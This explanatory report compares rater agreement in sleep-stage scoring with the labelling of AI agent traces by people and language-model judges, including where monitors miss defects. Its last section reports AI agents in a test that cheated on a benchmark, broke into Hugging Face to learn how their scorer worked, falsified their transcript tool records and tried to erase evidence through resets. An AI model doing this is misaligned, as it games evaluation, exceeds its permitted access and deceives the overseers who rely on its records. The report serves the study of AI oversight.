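*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* gives mixed evidence on whether suggested labels anchor annotators. The first annotator worked with candidate labels from keyword searches and a language model, while the second saw no suggestions. On the type of failure in the GitHub records, the first annotator's kappa with a language model was 0.81 and the second's was 0.65, which is the pattern anchoring would produce. But for the records from papers, both figures were 0.72.

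How easily a reviewer can check a draft also depends on its source. For *CUA-Recovery*, a program located the cause of each failure by comparing the run with a reference solution that contained the correct value at every step, and people then checked the result. If an agent ordered three items where the reference had two, a reviewer can confirm the recorded discrepancy directly. A language model's suggestion that the agent "acted on a false premise" is itself a judgement, so a reviewer has less to check it against.

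A team could measure the influence of its drafts by giving some reviewers the draft and others only the trace, then comparing both groups with reviewers from another team. It would need to record where each label came from. Annotrace records whether a person or a model produced each answer, and a suggestion never overwrites a label a person has already chosen. If a person edits a suggestion, however, Annotrace records the result as that person's own, so an analyst studying anchoring would also need to keep the original suggestion.

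## When raters are shown the same intermediate findings

Researchers can give raters a draft label to accept or change, or they can answer only the smaller questions the label depends on, such as whether an epoch contains a spindle, and let raters choose the label. When researchers tried the second approach with sleep recordings and with AI conversations, agreement rose sharply in both cases. Higher agreement doesn't show that the labels became more accurate, because raters who work from the same findings also share any mistakes in them.

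### Computed answers for sleep scorers

Younes and Hanly (2016), in *Minimizing Interrater Variability in Staging Sleep by Use of Computer-Derived Features*, traced most disagreement between sleep scorers to three judgements made by eye: whether waking EEG fills more than 15 seconds of an epoch, whether a spindle or K-complex is present, and whether slow waves add up to more than six seconds. In *Factors affecting discrepancies between scorers in manual sleep spindle detections*, two skilled scorers marked spindles in recordings from ten young men. One found about 2.4 times as many as the other, and their kappa was 0.41.

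Younes and Hanly used 56 nights, scored as in Younes, Raneri and Hanly, with a third technologist also editing the program's labels. That made seven human scorings per night. The two main technologists had each edited their own labels, and the researchers then modified these two edited versions separately, using computed sleep depth and slow-wave duration and the spindles and K-complexes that software had identified. The two versions matched in 78.9% of epochs before this step and 96.5% after it.

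The experiment used one set of measurements to correct two finished hypnograms. Younes and Hanly conclude that giving scorers the measurements during manual scoring can greatly reduce disagreement. That is plausible, but scorers could ignore a measurement, so the gain might be smaller than in the experiment.

They did look for errors, which they defined as changes to a stage that nobody had chosen in any of the seven scorings. These made up 7.1% of epochs for one technologist and 6.9% for the other. The two modified hypnograms differed in only 3.5% of epochs, so at least half of each technologist's errors were shared. These shared errors, which made up at least 3.6% of all epochs, counted towards the 96.5% agreement.

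The computer may have been right in some of these cases, since three people can all misjudge the length of a slow wave. The test is also lenient, because a wrong change to an equivocal epoch would often match a stage that someone had once chosen. Younes, Raneri and Hanly had earlier estimated that 28% of epochs were equivocal. A doubtful stage would also pass if the program had suggested it and a technologist had left it unchanged. According to Sleep Review (2020), Younes developed Michele, the scoring system named in the paper, so a replication by people with no stake in the software would be useful.

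### Scorers who could overrule the computer

In *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times* (Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman, 2022), twelve technicians from one Dutch sleep centre scored recordings by hand, then rescored them at least four months later by correcting a program's output. Each task used five nights. Agreement between scorers (kappa) rose from 0.76 to 0.80 for sleep stages and from 0.72 to 0.91 for leg movements.

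The median number of drops in blood oxygen also rose, from 6.5 an hour by hand to 12.0 with the program, and the technicians' agreement on that number rose from 0.84 to 0.98 (where 1 is perfect). Either the technicians had been missing nearly half of the drops, or the program marked too many and they didn't remove the extra ones. The rise in agreement fits both explanations. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman still treat it as an improvement in the quality of diagnosis, but they also call it risky to assume that all scorers are equally valid.

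The gain for sleep stages was much smaller than in some earlier work. In one cited study, kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.99, but the two experts changed the program's scoring of only 4% of epochs on average. Agreement seems to depend heavily on how much of the decision scorers leave to the computer.

### Failure labels from a report of signals

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines how often something went wrong in a conversation without any sign that the user had noticed. It uses WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, labelled each conversation as having no failure, a visible failure, an invisible failure or a mixture. They also sorted the invisible failures into more specific kinds, such as the "confidence trap", in which the AI states something false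 with certainty and the user accepts it.

Potts and Sudhof considered the agreement too low when the models chose labels directly from the conversation, so they split the work into two stages. Opus, GPT-5.4 and a third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first tagged each turn with any of 63 signals that applied. Fifty concern the AI, such as contradicting itself, and 13 concern the user, such as expressing frustration. Opus and GPT-5.4 then chose the final labels without seeing the conversation, using a short report of all three models' tags that noted where they agreed and disagreed. The table compares three versions of the procedure on 10,000 conversations.

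| What the two models saw | Raw agreement on failure | Kappa on failure | Kappa on specific kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 86% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Report of signals only | 94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Both | 91% | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Potts and Sudhof call the signals-only version "clearly superior" and used it, with Opus as the sole rater, to label 100,000 conversations. Their main finding, that 79% of failures are invisible, comes from those labels. They compared the three versions only by agreement and did not test which one gave the right label most often.

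Much of the original disagreement remains, but it now occurs during tagging. Kappa was 0.65 for tags on signals about the AI and 0.59 for tags on signals about the user. The confidence trap depends on whether the AI made a factual error and whether it showed false confidence, and the taggers' kappas for these were 0.49 and 0.46. Yet the two models reached 0.92 on the confidence trap when they worked from the report, compared with 0.51 when they worked from the conversation. They had disagreed about the facts during tagging, but they then read the same report of that disagreement and interpreted it the same way.

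The 0.84 therefore measures how consistently two models interpret a shared report, not how reliable the whole procedure is from conversation to label. To measure the reliability of the whole procedure, the researchers would need two reports on each conversation from separate groups of taggers, with each rater seeing only one. Both raters had contributed to the shared report, so each could see evidence of what the other had found. That would raise their agreement, just as two sleep scorers would agree more often if they swapped notes before choosing a stage.

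The drop from 0.84 to 0.77 when the models also saw the conversation is hard to interpret. Long conversations may distract a rater who already has the relevant facts. They may also contain evidence that is missing from the tags or contradicts them, which one model noticed and the other didn't. Reading the conversations whose labels changed could help show which explanation is right.

### From agreement to correctness

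The argument for choosing a procedure by how often raters agree goes roughly as follows. Raters make mistakes independently, so they seldom choose the same wrong label, and a label that two raters share is probably right. A new procedure that makes raters agree more often must therefore make them right more often.

With only two possible labels, and two raters who each have the same chance *p* of being right, the argument can be written as a formula:

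agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Raters who are right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of cases, and those who are right 90% of the time will agree on 82%. A rise in agreement from 68% to 82% would then be good evidence that accuracy had risen by ten points.

The formula holds only if the raters' errors are independent, and language models' errors often aren't, even before the models see a shared report. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of their ten model judges. Under the standard formula for *n* correlated judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.21), the ten are worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth five independent ones. Errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

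In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, individual models' scores correlated at about 0.83 with each other but only about 0.65 with those of individual people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automated judge also agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Noise in the human labels could explain some of this gap, so it doesn't prove that the automated judges share errors. But it does make a high kappa between Opus and GPT-5.4 weaker evidence than the same kappa between two unrelated people.

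The assumption that separate mistakes seldom coincide is also weaker when only a few labels are plausible. If an epoch could only be N2 or N3, two scorers who both get it wrong will give the same wrong label. This does little harm while mistakes are rare and independent, since two scorers who are each wrong 10% of the time will both be wrong only 1% of the time.

The last step of the argument, from higher agreement to higher accuracy, fails most clearly here. A rise in agreement shows a rise in accuracy only if the raters' mistakes are as independent under the new procedure as they were under the old one. A shared report makes them less independent, because both raters start from any false finding it contains and neither has a chance to notice anything important it omits.

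A summary of an agent trace can also leave out an important finding. If a summariser reads the invented trace with the failed leap-year test but reports only that the agent ran the tests after its last edit and then claimed success, every reviewer who works from that summary will call the agent's message accurate. Kappa won't reveal the error, because it measures only how well the reviewers agree.

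### How a bad detector can raise agreement

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 epochs, 500 contain a spindle, which makes them N2, and 500 don't, which makes them N1. Two scorers working by eye are each right in 90% of epochs. Their mistakes are independent, and each scorer mistakes N2 for N1 as often as N1 for N2.

Both scorers now see the output of a spindle detector that is wrong in 200 of the epochs, missing 100 spindles and falsely reporting 100. We assume that the scorers accept every correct finding and that each independently notices one in ten of the wrong ones. In those 200 epochs, both scorers will be right in 2, both will be wrong in 162, and they will disagree in 36.

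| | By eye | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 802 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 162 |
| One right and one wrong | 180 | 36 |
| Agreement | 82% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy of each scorer | 90% | 82% |

When scorers use the detector instead of scoring by eye, kappa rises from 0.64 to 0.93, but each scorer becomes less accurate, and the share of agreed labels that are correct falls from 99% to 83%. A laboratory that sends disputed epochs to a senior colleague would send 36 instead of 180, and the 162 shared mistakes would enter the hypnogram without review.

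A good detector would also raise agreement. If it were wrong in only 50 epochs and the scorers trusted it just as much, they would agree on 99% and each would be right in about 96%. If it were no better than chance, they would still agree on 91%, but each would be right in only 55%. Agreement mostly reflects how far the scorers trust the detector, since it changes by eight points between the best detector and the worst, while accuracy changes by about 40.

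Real scorers would soon stop trusting a coin toss. They would find it harder to spot a detector that is right about most spindles but consistently misses faint ones, because they are unsure about faint spindles themselves.

### Whether smaller questions are easier to check

If one scorer labels an epoch N2 and another labels it N1, the labels alone don't show why they disagree. But when the record includes a spindle nine seconds into the epoch, lasting 0.7 seconds, anyone can go to that point and measure it. Recording these smaller findings makes mistakes easier to locate, and fixing a faulty detector can correct thousands of labels at once.

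The tags in Potts and Sudhof's study have the same advantage. A reader can look up an alleged factual error, or find the two statements that supposedly contradict each other. The separate kappas also show which tags need work. Agreement was 0.81 on whether the AI acknowledged a correction, but only 0.20 on whether it made a silent assumption. (Concrete wording doesn't guarantee agreement, since the taggers reached only 0.26 on whether the AI referred back to the user's own words.)

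Someone still has to check the tags against the original conversation, and raters who see only the report can't. The final rater is therefore least able to correct a mistake in the version of the procedure with the highest kappa.

Checking the tags one by one also won't reveal a failure for which no tag exists. If an assistant repeated a third person's home address, none of the 63 signals would record it directly. Potts and Sudhof label failures that fit no other description "mystery failure". Only 10 of the 100,000 conversations received this label, which they take as a sign that they have few blind spots. But the rater that assigned it saw only the tags, so it would probably have chosen "no failure" for a conversation whose failure left no trace in them. The count of 10 is therefore weak evidence of how many such conversations there are.

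The reply also works better for sleep than for conversations. In sleep scoring, correct features combined by the AASM's rules give the correct stage by definition. With conversations, every tag could be correct and the final label still wrong, because no shared rule specifies which combination of tags counts as a failure.

### Telling a real gain from a shared error

One test is to give the two raters findings from different detectors. If agreement stays high, the quirks of a single detector can't explain it. With spindles, agreement might well fall. In *Automatic Sleep Spindle Detection and Genetic Influence Estimation Using Continuous Wavelet Transform*, two detectors ran on deep sleep from 16 naps and found similar numbers of spindles, but each missed about a third of the ones the other found, and their average kappa was 0.56. Spindles don't affect the stage in deep sleep, and the detectors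 may agree better in N2, but two scorers who relied on different detectors would still be unlikely to match in 96.5% of epochs. For conversations, using different models would be a weaker test because their errors are correlated, so people should write at least some of the reports.

A second group of raters who never see the findings can serve as a check. In the spindle example, a third scorer who works by eye and is right 90% of the time would agree with each of the others on 82% of epochs before they had a detector, 76% after they used the bad one, and 86% after they used the good one. Agreement with the third scorer therefore falls with the bad detector and rises with the good one, while agreement between the two original scorers rises with either. Younes and Hanly report excellent agreement between each modified scoring and the same technologist's initial one. This is somewhat reassuring,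 but the modified scoring began as an edited copy of the initial one.

Held-out raters can't expose a mistake they also make. If most people overlook faint spindles, a detector that overlooks them too will look excellent. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace human annotators, acknowledges that every test that uses human labels as the reference has this limitation. *JABER* (2026) addresses it by considering two explanations for each label, that it is correct or that the judges share a bias, and updating the probability of both as more judgements come in.

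The strongest check is to compare the labels with a criterion that doesn't depend on the raters. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), the two authors independently scored 102 pairs of database entries for whether both entries referred to the same thing. They reported a kappa of 0.90, and separately compared their scores with the known answers. An outside criterion is harder to find for sleep stages, because the manual defines them, but it is easy to find for many agent traces. A team can rerun the tests that an agent claimed to have passed, or plant known failures in a set of traces and count how many the reviewers catch with the summary and without it.

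## Automated raters and the human labels behind them

A scoring program can label a whole night of sleep in seconds, and the best ones agree with a panel of human scorers about as well as the panel's members do. These programs learned from human labels, so they also reproduce the scorers' habits. Language models that judge AI logs usually haven't been trained on human labels for the particular task, and their agreement with human reviewers varies much more from model to model.

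### From signals to stage probabilities

*An open-source, high-performance tool for automated sleep staging* (Vallat and Walker, 2021) describes each step of YASA, a free scoring program. YASA takes one EEG, one EOG and one chin EMG signal and filters out very slow and very fast activity. For each 30-second epoch, it then calculates numbers called features, such as the strength of slow waves, the ratio of slow to fast activity and the irregularity of the signal. It doesn't search for individual spindles or eye movements, so, unlike the program by Hardarson and colleagues, it never applies the AASM's criteria directly.

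Human scorers look at neighbouring epochs, and YASA does the equivalent by averaging each feature over seven and a half minutes, with the most weight on the current epoch, and again over the previous two minutes. It expresses these averages relative to the rest of the person's night, because brain waves differ between people. It also uses the time since the recording began, because deep sleep tends to come early and REM sleep late.

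A classifier made of 500 small decision trees turns the features into a probability for each stage. Vallat and Walker trained it on 3,163 nights that technicians had labelled, almost four million epochs in all. They gave each N1 epoch 2.2 times the weight of an N2 epoch because N1 is so rare that the classifier would otherwise seldom choose it. The hypnogram shows the most probable stage in each epoch, and the full set of probabilities provides a hypnodensity without needing a dozen scorers.

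U-Sleep, another well-known program, is a neural network that needs no hand-chosen features. It takes one EEG and one EOG signal, compresses them through a series of layers, expands them again and produces a probability for each of the five sleep stages in every epoch. If a recording has several such pairs of signals, U-Sleep averages the results.

Neither program depends much on the chin signal, although low chin tone is part of the AASM's definition of R. U-Sleep doesn't use it. YASA's median accuracy was 87.5% with all three signals and the sleeper's age and sex, 86.9% with one EEG and one EOG signal, and 85.1% with a single EEG signal. U-Sleep also seems to work with electrode pairings other than those the manual recommends. Its original code had a bug in how it combined electrodes, yet it reached an average F1 score (which penalises both missed and false detections) of 79%, compared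 with 76.5% for a corrected version.

The programs can evidently predict scorers' labels without some of the signals the manual tells scorers to use. This works as long as the remaining signals correlate with the missing ones in the usual way, which is less certain for patients unlike those in the training data. Bakker and colleagues collected published tests of neural networks for sleep staging. Kappa averaged 0.80 when the test nights came from the same collections as the training nights, and 0.70 when they came from new ones. The lowest figure, 0.60, was for people with Parkinson's disease.

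### Why a program can match the majority better than a scorer does

Bakker and colleagues tested Somnolyzer, a Philips program trained on more than 1.8 million labels by 30 experts in eight laboratories. They compared the program, and each scorer in turn, with the majority of the other scorers. On the nights with six scorers, kappa was 0.78 for the program and 0.69 for the average scorer. On the other two sets of nights, it was 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.75 against 0.67. The program agreed with the majority more closely than any of the scorers did on about half of the 95 nights (the paper gives both 57% and 47%).

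Averaging is enough to explain how a program can match a panel's majority label more often than the kind of scorers it learned from do. Suppose 100 epochs each contain slightly more than six seconds of slow waves, which makes them N3, but 70% of scorers underestimate the total by eye and choose N2. A program trained on many such labels learns that N2 is the most likely answer and chooses it every time, as does the majority of a large panel.

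| | Epochs matching the panel's majority | Epochs correct by the manual |
|---|---|---|
| A typical scorer | 70 | 30 |
| The program | 100 | 0 |

The program reproduces the mistake that most scorers make, but not the variation between scorers. If 70% of scorers had instead judged the waves correctly, the program would have been right in all 100 epochs and a typical scorer in 70. The program would agree with the majority equally often in both cases, so we can't tell from a kappa of 0.78 whether the program or a typical scorer is closer to the truth.

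The results for N3 depend heavily on the panel. On the nights with six scorers, Somnolyzer found 92% of the epochs that the majority called N3, but only 60% of the epochs it labelled N3 had that majority label. On the nights with twelve scorers, it found only 66% of the majority's N3 epochs, but 92% of its N3 labels matched the majority. The program therefore scores too much N3 by the first panel's standard and too little by the second's. The patients also differed, but Bakker and colleagues attribute most of the change to the human scorers, since the program was the same.

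They conclude that doctors can interpret the program's output without anyone editing it first. That is reasonable if the aim is to match a panel's label. The program's probabilities also predict well how a panel would divide. Their correlation with the share of scorers choosing each stage was 0.91 overall, though only 0.72 to 0.74 for N1.

Bakker and colleagues want rival programs tested on the same large collection, such as the recordings in the AASM's scoring test. For an earlier program, the AASM had supplied a single recording of 150 epochs, which Bakker and colleagues consider too little to support a product for widespread use. Certification based on a larger test would help laboratories choose software, but it would still certify only agreement with a panel. Sleep foundation models have the same limit. They first learn general patterns from many recordings without stage labels, but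 developers still use human labels to turn those patterns into stages and to grade the result.

### Confidence, and which epochs to check

Vallat and Walker also tested YASA on 75 nights that five technicians had each scored. Its median accuracy against their consensus was 86.6% for healthy people and 84.3% for people with sleep apnoea, similar to that of most of the technicians. It was right in 91% of epochs during stable sleep but only 69% of those within 90 seconds of a stage change. Human scorers also disagree most around transitions, so some of these errors may be defensible labels. In a larger test on 585 nights, when YASA's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right about three-quarters of the time.

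The probabilities help identify these errors. YASA was right in 94% of epochs when it gave its chosen stage a probability of at least 80%, compared with 64% when the probability was lower. A laboratory could therefore accept the high-probability labels and have a person check the rest.

Researchers working with the university hospital in Bern tested this approach with U-Sleep. They trained a second network to estimate how much probability U-Sleep had given to the stage a physician would choose, and a low estimate signalled a likely disagreement. Without review, kappa between U-Sleep and the physicians was 0.74 to 0.79, depending on who had scored the nights. To raise it to 0.90, a physician would need to review 19% to 29% of epochs, or more than half if the epochs were picked at random.

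However, the review was simulated. The researchers replaced U-Sleep's labels with ones physicians had already given, so every reviewed epoch was bound to match. The physicians had also scored the nights without seeing U-Sleep's suggestions, whereas a real reviewer would normally see them. Even at 0.90, many disagreements remain, and a physician would have to review nearly half the epochs to find 90% of them.

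### What reviewers do with a program's labels

In *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* (Choo, Mok and colleagues, 2023), technologists at a Singapore hospital reviewed every label that a program gave to 86 nights of sleep. The hospital had scored the same nights by hand at least six months earlier, and an outside company had scored them too. The table shows how often the program's labels matched these human labels before and after the review.

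| Compared with | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's earlier scoring | 79.6% | 82.2% |
| The outside scorer | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Epochs on which both had agreed | 89.4% | 89.8% |

The technologists changed 11.6% of the labels, mostly bringing them closer to the hospital's own scoring habits. Choo and colleagues, some of whom worked for the software's maker, conclude that a thorough review of the stages introduced bias. The hospital may equally have been right and the outside scorer wrong. But the review made almost no difference where the two human scorings agreed (last row), which suggests that it corrected few clear mistakes. Reviewing the program's labels took 32 minutes a night, compared with about 71 minutes for scoring by hand.

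Reviewers can also be too willing to accept a suggestion. In *World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2026), 16 technologists scored one hour of sleep, recorded simultaneously with laboratory equipment and a kit people can attach themselves at home. They scored each recording twice, once without help and once with a suggested stage on half the epochs. All the suggestions came from one human technologist, with deliberate errors added, but the software presented half as coming from AI. The table shows how often the technologists matched the majority label.

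| Recording | No suggestions | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory equipment | 85% | 91% | 82% |
| Home kit | 81% | 88% | 74% |

Wrong suggestions did more harm on recordings from the home kit, which most of the technologists had never scored before. The technologists' accuracy did not differ significantly between suggestions labelled as human and those labelled as AI.

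The true effects may be smaller than those in the table, because Holm and colleagues compared each group with the average for all epochs. The technologist behind the suggestions was more likely to match the majority on easy epochs, where the others would have done well anyway. Many of the wrong suggestions probably fell on hard epochs, where the others would have done worse even without a suggestion.

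Suggestions were wrong in 32% of cases for the laboratory recording and 42% for the home kit, partly by design. Because of these errors, they brought no significant overall gain on the laboratory recording, and accuracy on the home kit fell from 81% to 78%. This result matters for confidence-based review, which sends people the epochs on which the program is least reliable. YASA's low-confidence labels were wrong 36% of the time, about as often as the suggestions in this experiment. A laboratory might do better to hide the program's label on those epochs until the reviewer has chosen one.

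### Language models as judges

Developers train a program such as U-Sleep on millions of human labels for the same task it will perform. A general-purpose language model used as a judge usually gets only a codebook in its instructions, and how it applies the codebook depends on its general training. It hasn't learned the average judgment of a panel of human raters, so anyone using it has to measure its agreement with people separately for each task.

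Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from their 21 models on three benchmarks. In one of these, MT-Bench, the models choose the better of two chatbot answers that human experts have already compared. The model with the highest kappa matched the experts 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Across all 21 models, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to agreement by chance.

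Chance agreement probably explains only part of the gap between 85% and a kappa of 0.51. The 85% leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. The paper puts chance agreement at about one-third, so a kappa of 0.51 would imply 67% raw agreement with ties included. On those figures, about half of the gap comes from counting ties (85% to 67%) and half from correcting for chance (67% to 51%). The judges still did much worse than their raw scores suggested, but a good part of their disagreement with the experts was over close calls.

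The benchmark also affected which judge looked best. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. Kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench. The expert preferences in MT-Bench may vary too much for any judge to match them closely, much as disagreement between scorers limits a sleep program's kappa.

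*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) is closer to labelling agent traces. Five models attempted 3,808 tasks that required tool calls in a particular order, and six judges assessed the results. The reference came from a program that checked the choice of tools, their parameters, the order of the calls and whether they covered the request. On the hardest tasks, when the judges didn't see the correct answer, all six agreed with the program 77% to 82% of the time, whatever their size.

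*AgentJudgeBench* reports that giving judges the correct answer didn't always help. It lowered agreement with the program by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because the judges marked any departure from the given answer as a mistake. The judge that best matched the program was not the one that best matched people in a separate check, so a team's choice of judge would depend on whether it took the program or people as its standard.

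### A judge with nowhere to file its findings

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated check on a live agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers read the full conversations and listed recurring problems. In one batch, the check caught two of nine such problems. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, although the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

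The language model judge in this system flagged more possible problems than these figures suggest. It scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, but the scores did not affect whether the conversation passed. A conversation could fail only if the agent gave no response, crashed or failed a fixed test. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of these notes led to a failure.

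The notes included 114 about problems with order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The judge had no category for either and filed 113 of these under brand voice. In one type of conversation, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would first check the cart against the allergy, but the judge filed the failure to do so under brand voice too. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people found had no matching category. Similarly, if the sleep-scoring manual had no N3, scorers would see the slow waves and have to write N2.

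The notes don't establish how well the judge performed. The judge flagged a possible bug in 57% of conversations, so some of the notes may have been false alarms. The study is better evidence about the codebook and the check built around the judge than about the model's ability to recognise defects.

Zhang and colleagues also discuss how to correct a count for defects that a judge misses. If the judge raises no false alarms, the calculation is simple:

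true number of defects = number flagged / share of defects the judge catches

If a judge catches 22% of bad conversations and flags 4 in 100, the corrected estimate is therefore about 18 bad conversations in 100. But if it flags none, the estimate is zero whatever the true share, so the correction is useless for a check that never flags anything.

### Severe and lenient judges

*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared how 16 models rated failures in coding traces on a scale from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic). Apollo started from real coding sessions and had a language model insert failures, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions, to produce 2,904 traces. Several models that knew what had been inserted set the reference score for each trace through a longer procedure.

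The judges differed in severity much as sleep scorers differ in how much N3 they find. In one trace, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process and changed live data. The reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, on the grounds that the fix was correct and nothing had broken, while GPT-5.5 gave it 7. In another trace, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. The reference score and Sonnet 4.6's score were both 2, while GPT-5.5 gave it 7.

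If a team sent every trace scoring at least 7 to a person, Sonnet 4.6 would miss the serious case, and GPT-5.5 would catch it but also send the harmless one. A judge's severity matters less if the team only wants to read the worst 50 traces, because a judge that scores every trace two points too low still puts them in the right order. Apollo Research therefore reports both rank correlation and the average distance from the reference score. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation of any single judge, at 0.90, while GPT-5.5's scores were closest to the reference scores, differing by 0.9 points on average.

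Averaging the two judges' scores improved both measures. Asking one model repeatedly helped much less, because repetition averages out random variation but not the model's bias. Models from the same company also tended to make the same errors. Errors correlated at up to 0.78 between two Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Agreement between judges from one company may therefore reflect only a shared bias, as it may between scorers from one laboratory. A judge that rates an agent from its own family raises a further problem.

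The reference has the same weakness, because language models produced it. Apollo Research acknowledges the circularity and says that the reference matched its researchers' own view in 99 of 100 traces checked by hand. This suggests that large mistakes are rare, but it isn't an independent test, because the researchers had adjusted the procedure until it matched their view. The rank correlation between Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 was 0.93, higher than that between any judge and the reference. The difference comes either from errors that the two models share or from errors in the reference.

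### When an automated rater should pass a case to a person

A confidence figure is useful for deciding what to review only if it tracks how often the label is right. YASA does reasonably well, with a median confidence of 86% and a median accuracy of 87% on its larger test set. For U-Sleep, the researchers could use the physicians' labels in Bern to check whether low confidence predicted disagreement.

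Calibration is harder to check for LLM judges. Norman and colleagues left it out of their study because most providers don't release the probabilities a model assigns to its words. A team can ask a judge to state its confidence in writing, but the team would need to test those statements against labelled traces before relying on them. Another option is to run judges from two companies and have a person review the traces on which they disagree, although this won't catch mistakes that both judges make.

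A judge also needs a "not enough evidence" label for questions that can't be answered from the log. Sleep programs assign a stage to every epoch and let the laboratory set a threshold for review, which works because one of the five stages has to apply. But an agent's log may not contain the answer to a question such as "Did the agent know the report was false?" If the codebook offers only yes and no, the judge has to guess, and a reader can't tell the guess from a finding.

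Even a well-calibrated judge can miss many instances of a rare behaviour. Suppose 20 of 1,000 traces contain a false report. The judge confidently clears 890 traces, confidently flags 10 and sends the other 100 to a person. If 6 of the false reports are among the 890, the judge is correct on 99.3% of the traces it clears, but it has missed 30% of the false reports. A team that checked a random 100 of the cleared traces would have about an even chance of finding none of the six.

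## Records that the recorded system can change

Sleep scorers assume that a channel may be noisy but doesn't respond to being scored. For example, the height of slow waves doesn't depend on whether someone will later look for N3. Wearing electrodes may well disturb a person's sleep, but the disturbance doesn't favour the label the person would like. An AI agent can break this assumption by altering the record of its own run. If developers train it on reviewers' labels, it can also learn to produce whatever gets a good label.

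### Loose electrodes and falsified records

An artefact is a part of a recording that comes from something other than the signal of interest. A loose electrode can fill an EEG channel with large swings unrelated to brain activity. Electrodes may come loose more often when a sleeper moves, but this isn't an attempt to hide a sleep stage. A falsified record is one that its subject has changed to mislead readers, and it may look cleaner than a genuine one.

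The difference between random data loss and tampering by agents matters when a team counts rare behaviour. Suppose 50 of 1,000 traces contain a false report. If a storage fault destroys 100 traces at random, about 45 of the remaining 900 will contain one, so the team will still find a rate of about 5%. If agents instead rewrite the evidence in half of the traces with false reports, the team will have all 1,000 traces but find a rate of 2.5%.

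People can also behave differently because of a test. A driver whose licence depends on a daytime sleep test may fight to stay awake, but the EEG still accurately records whether the driver sleeps. Pretending to be asleep is harder, because the EEG usually shows alpha waves when a person is awake with their eyes closed.

### Agents that expected a reader

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report.

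The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them ended up sharing an improvised message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They soon worked out how to produce the proof without the break-in. But they concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

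OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have submitted the proof and passed. Believing that someone would read their transcripts was enough to make them want to change them. At least 20% expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. By contrast, the AASM can publish its sleep-scoring criteria without changing the brain waves being scored.

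The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the original chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that the agents had falsified. The falsifications found were small tests and easy to spot, but the search missed some the investigators already knew about, and more thorough falsification would have been harder to detect.

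Most transcripts also lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments sometimes reset. Those gaps are artefacts, but some agents tried to cause resets deliberately, and at least one considered doing so to remove evidence of cheating. The investigators saw no sign that any attempt succeeded, though a successful one might have erased the evidence that it happened. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a gap alone whether it was accidental.

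The agents seem to have left their chain of thought unaltered, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but one possibility they suggest is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, so the agents may never have learned to account for anyone grading it.

This complicates the use of a codebook that ranks the tool record above the chain of thought, as the four checks for the leap-year trace do. That ranking makes sense as long as the agent can't change the tool record. In some of these transcripts, the chain of thought was better evidence of what had happened.

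### Why the agents joined the attack

To find out why agents joined, the investigators used copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as analysis agents. The copies read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and tagged every reason each of the 100 expressed.

| Reason expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
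| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

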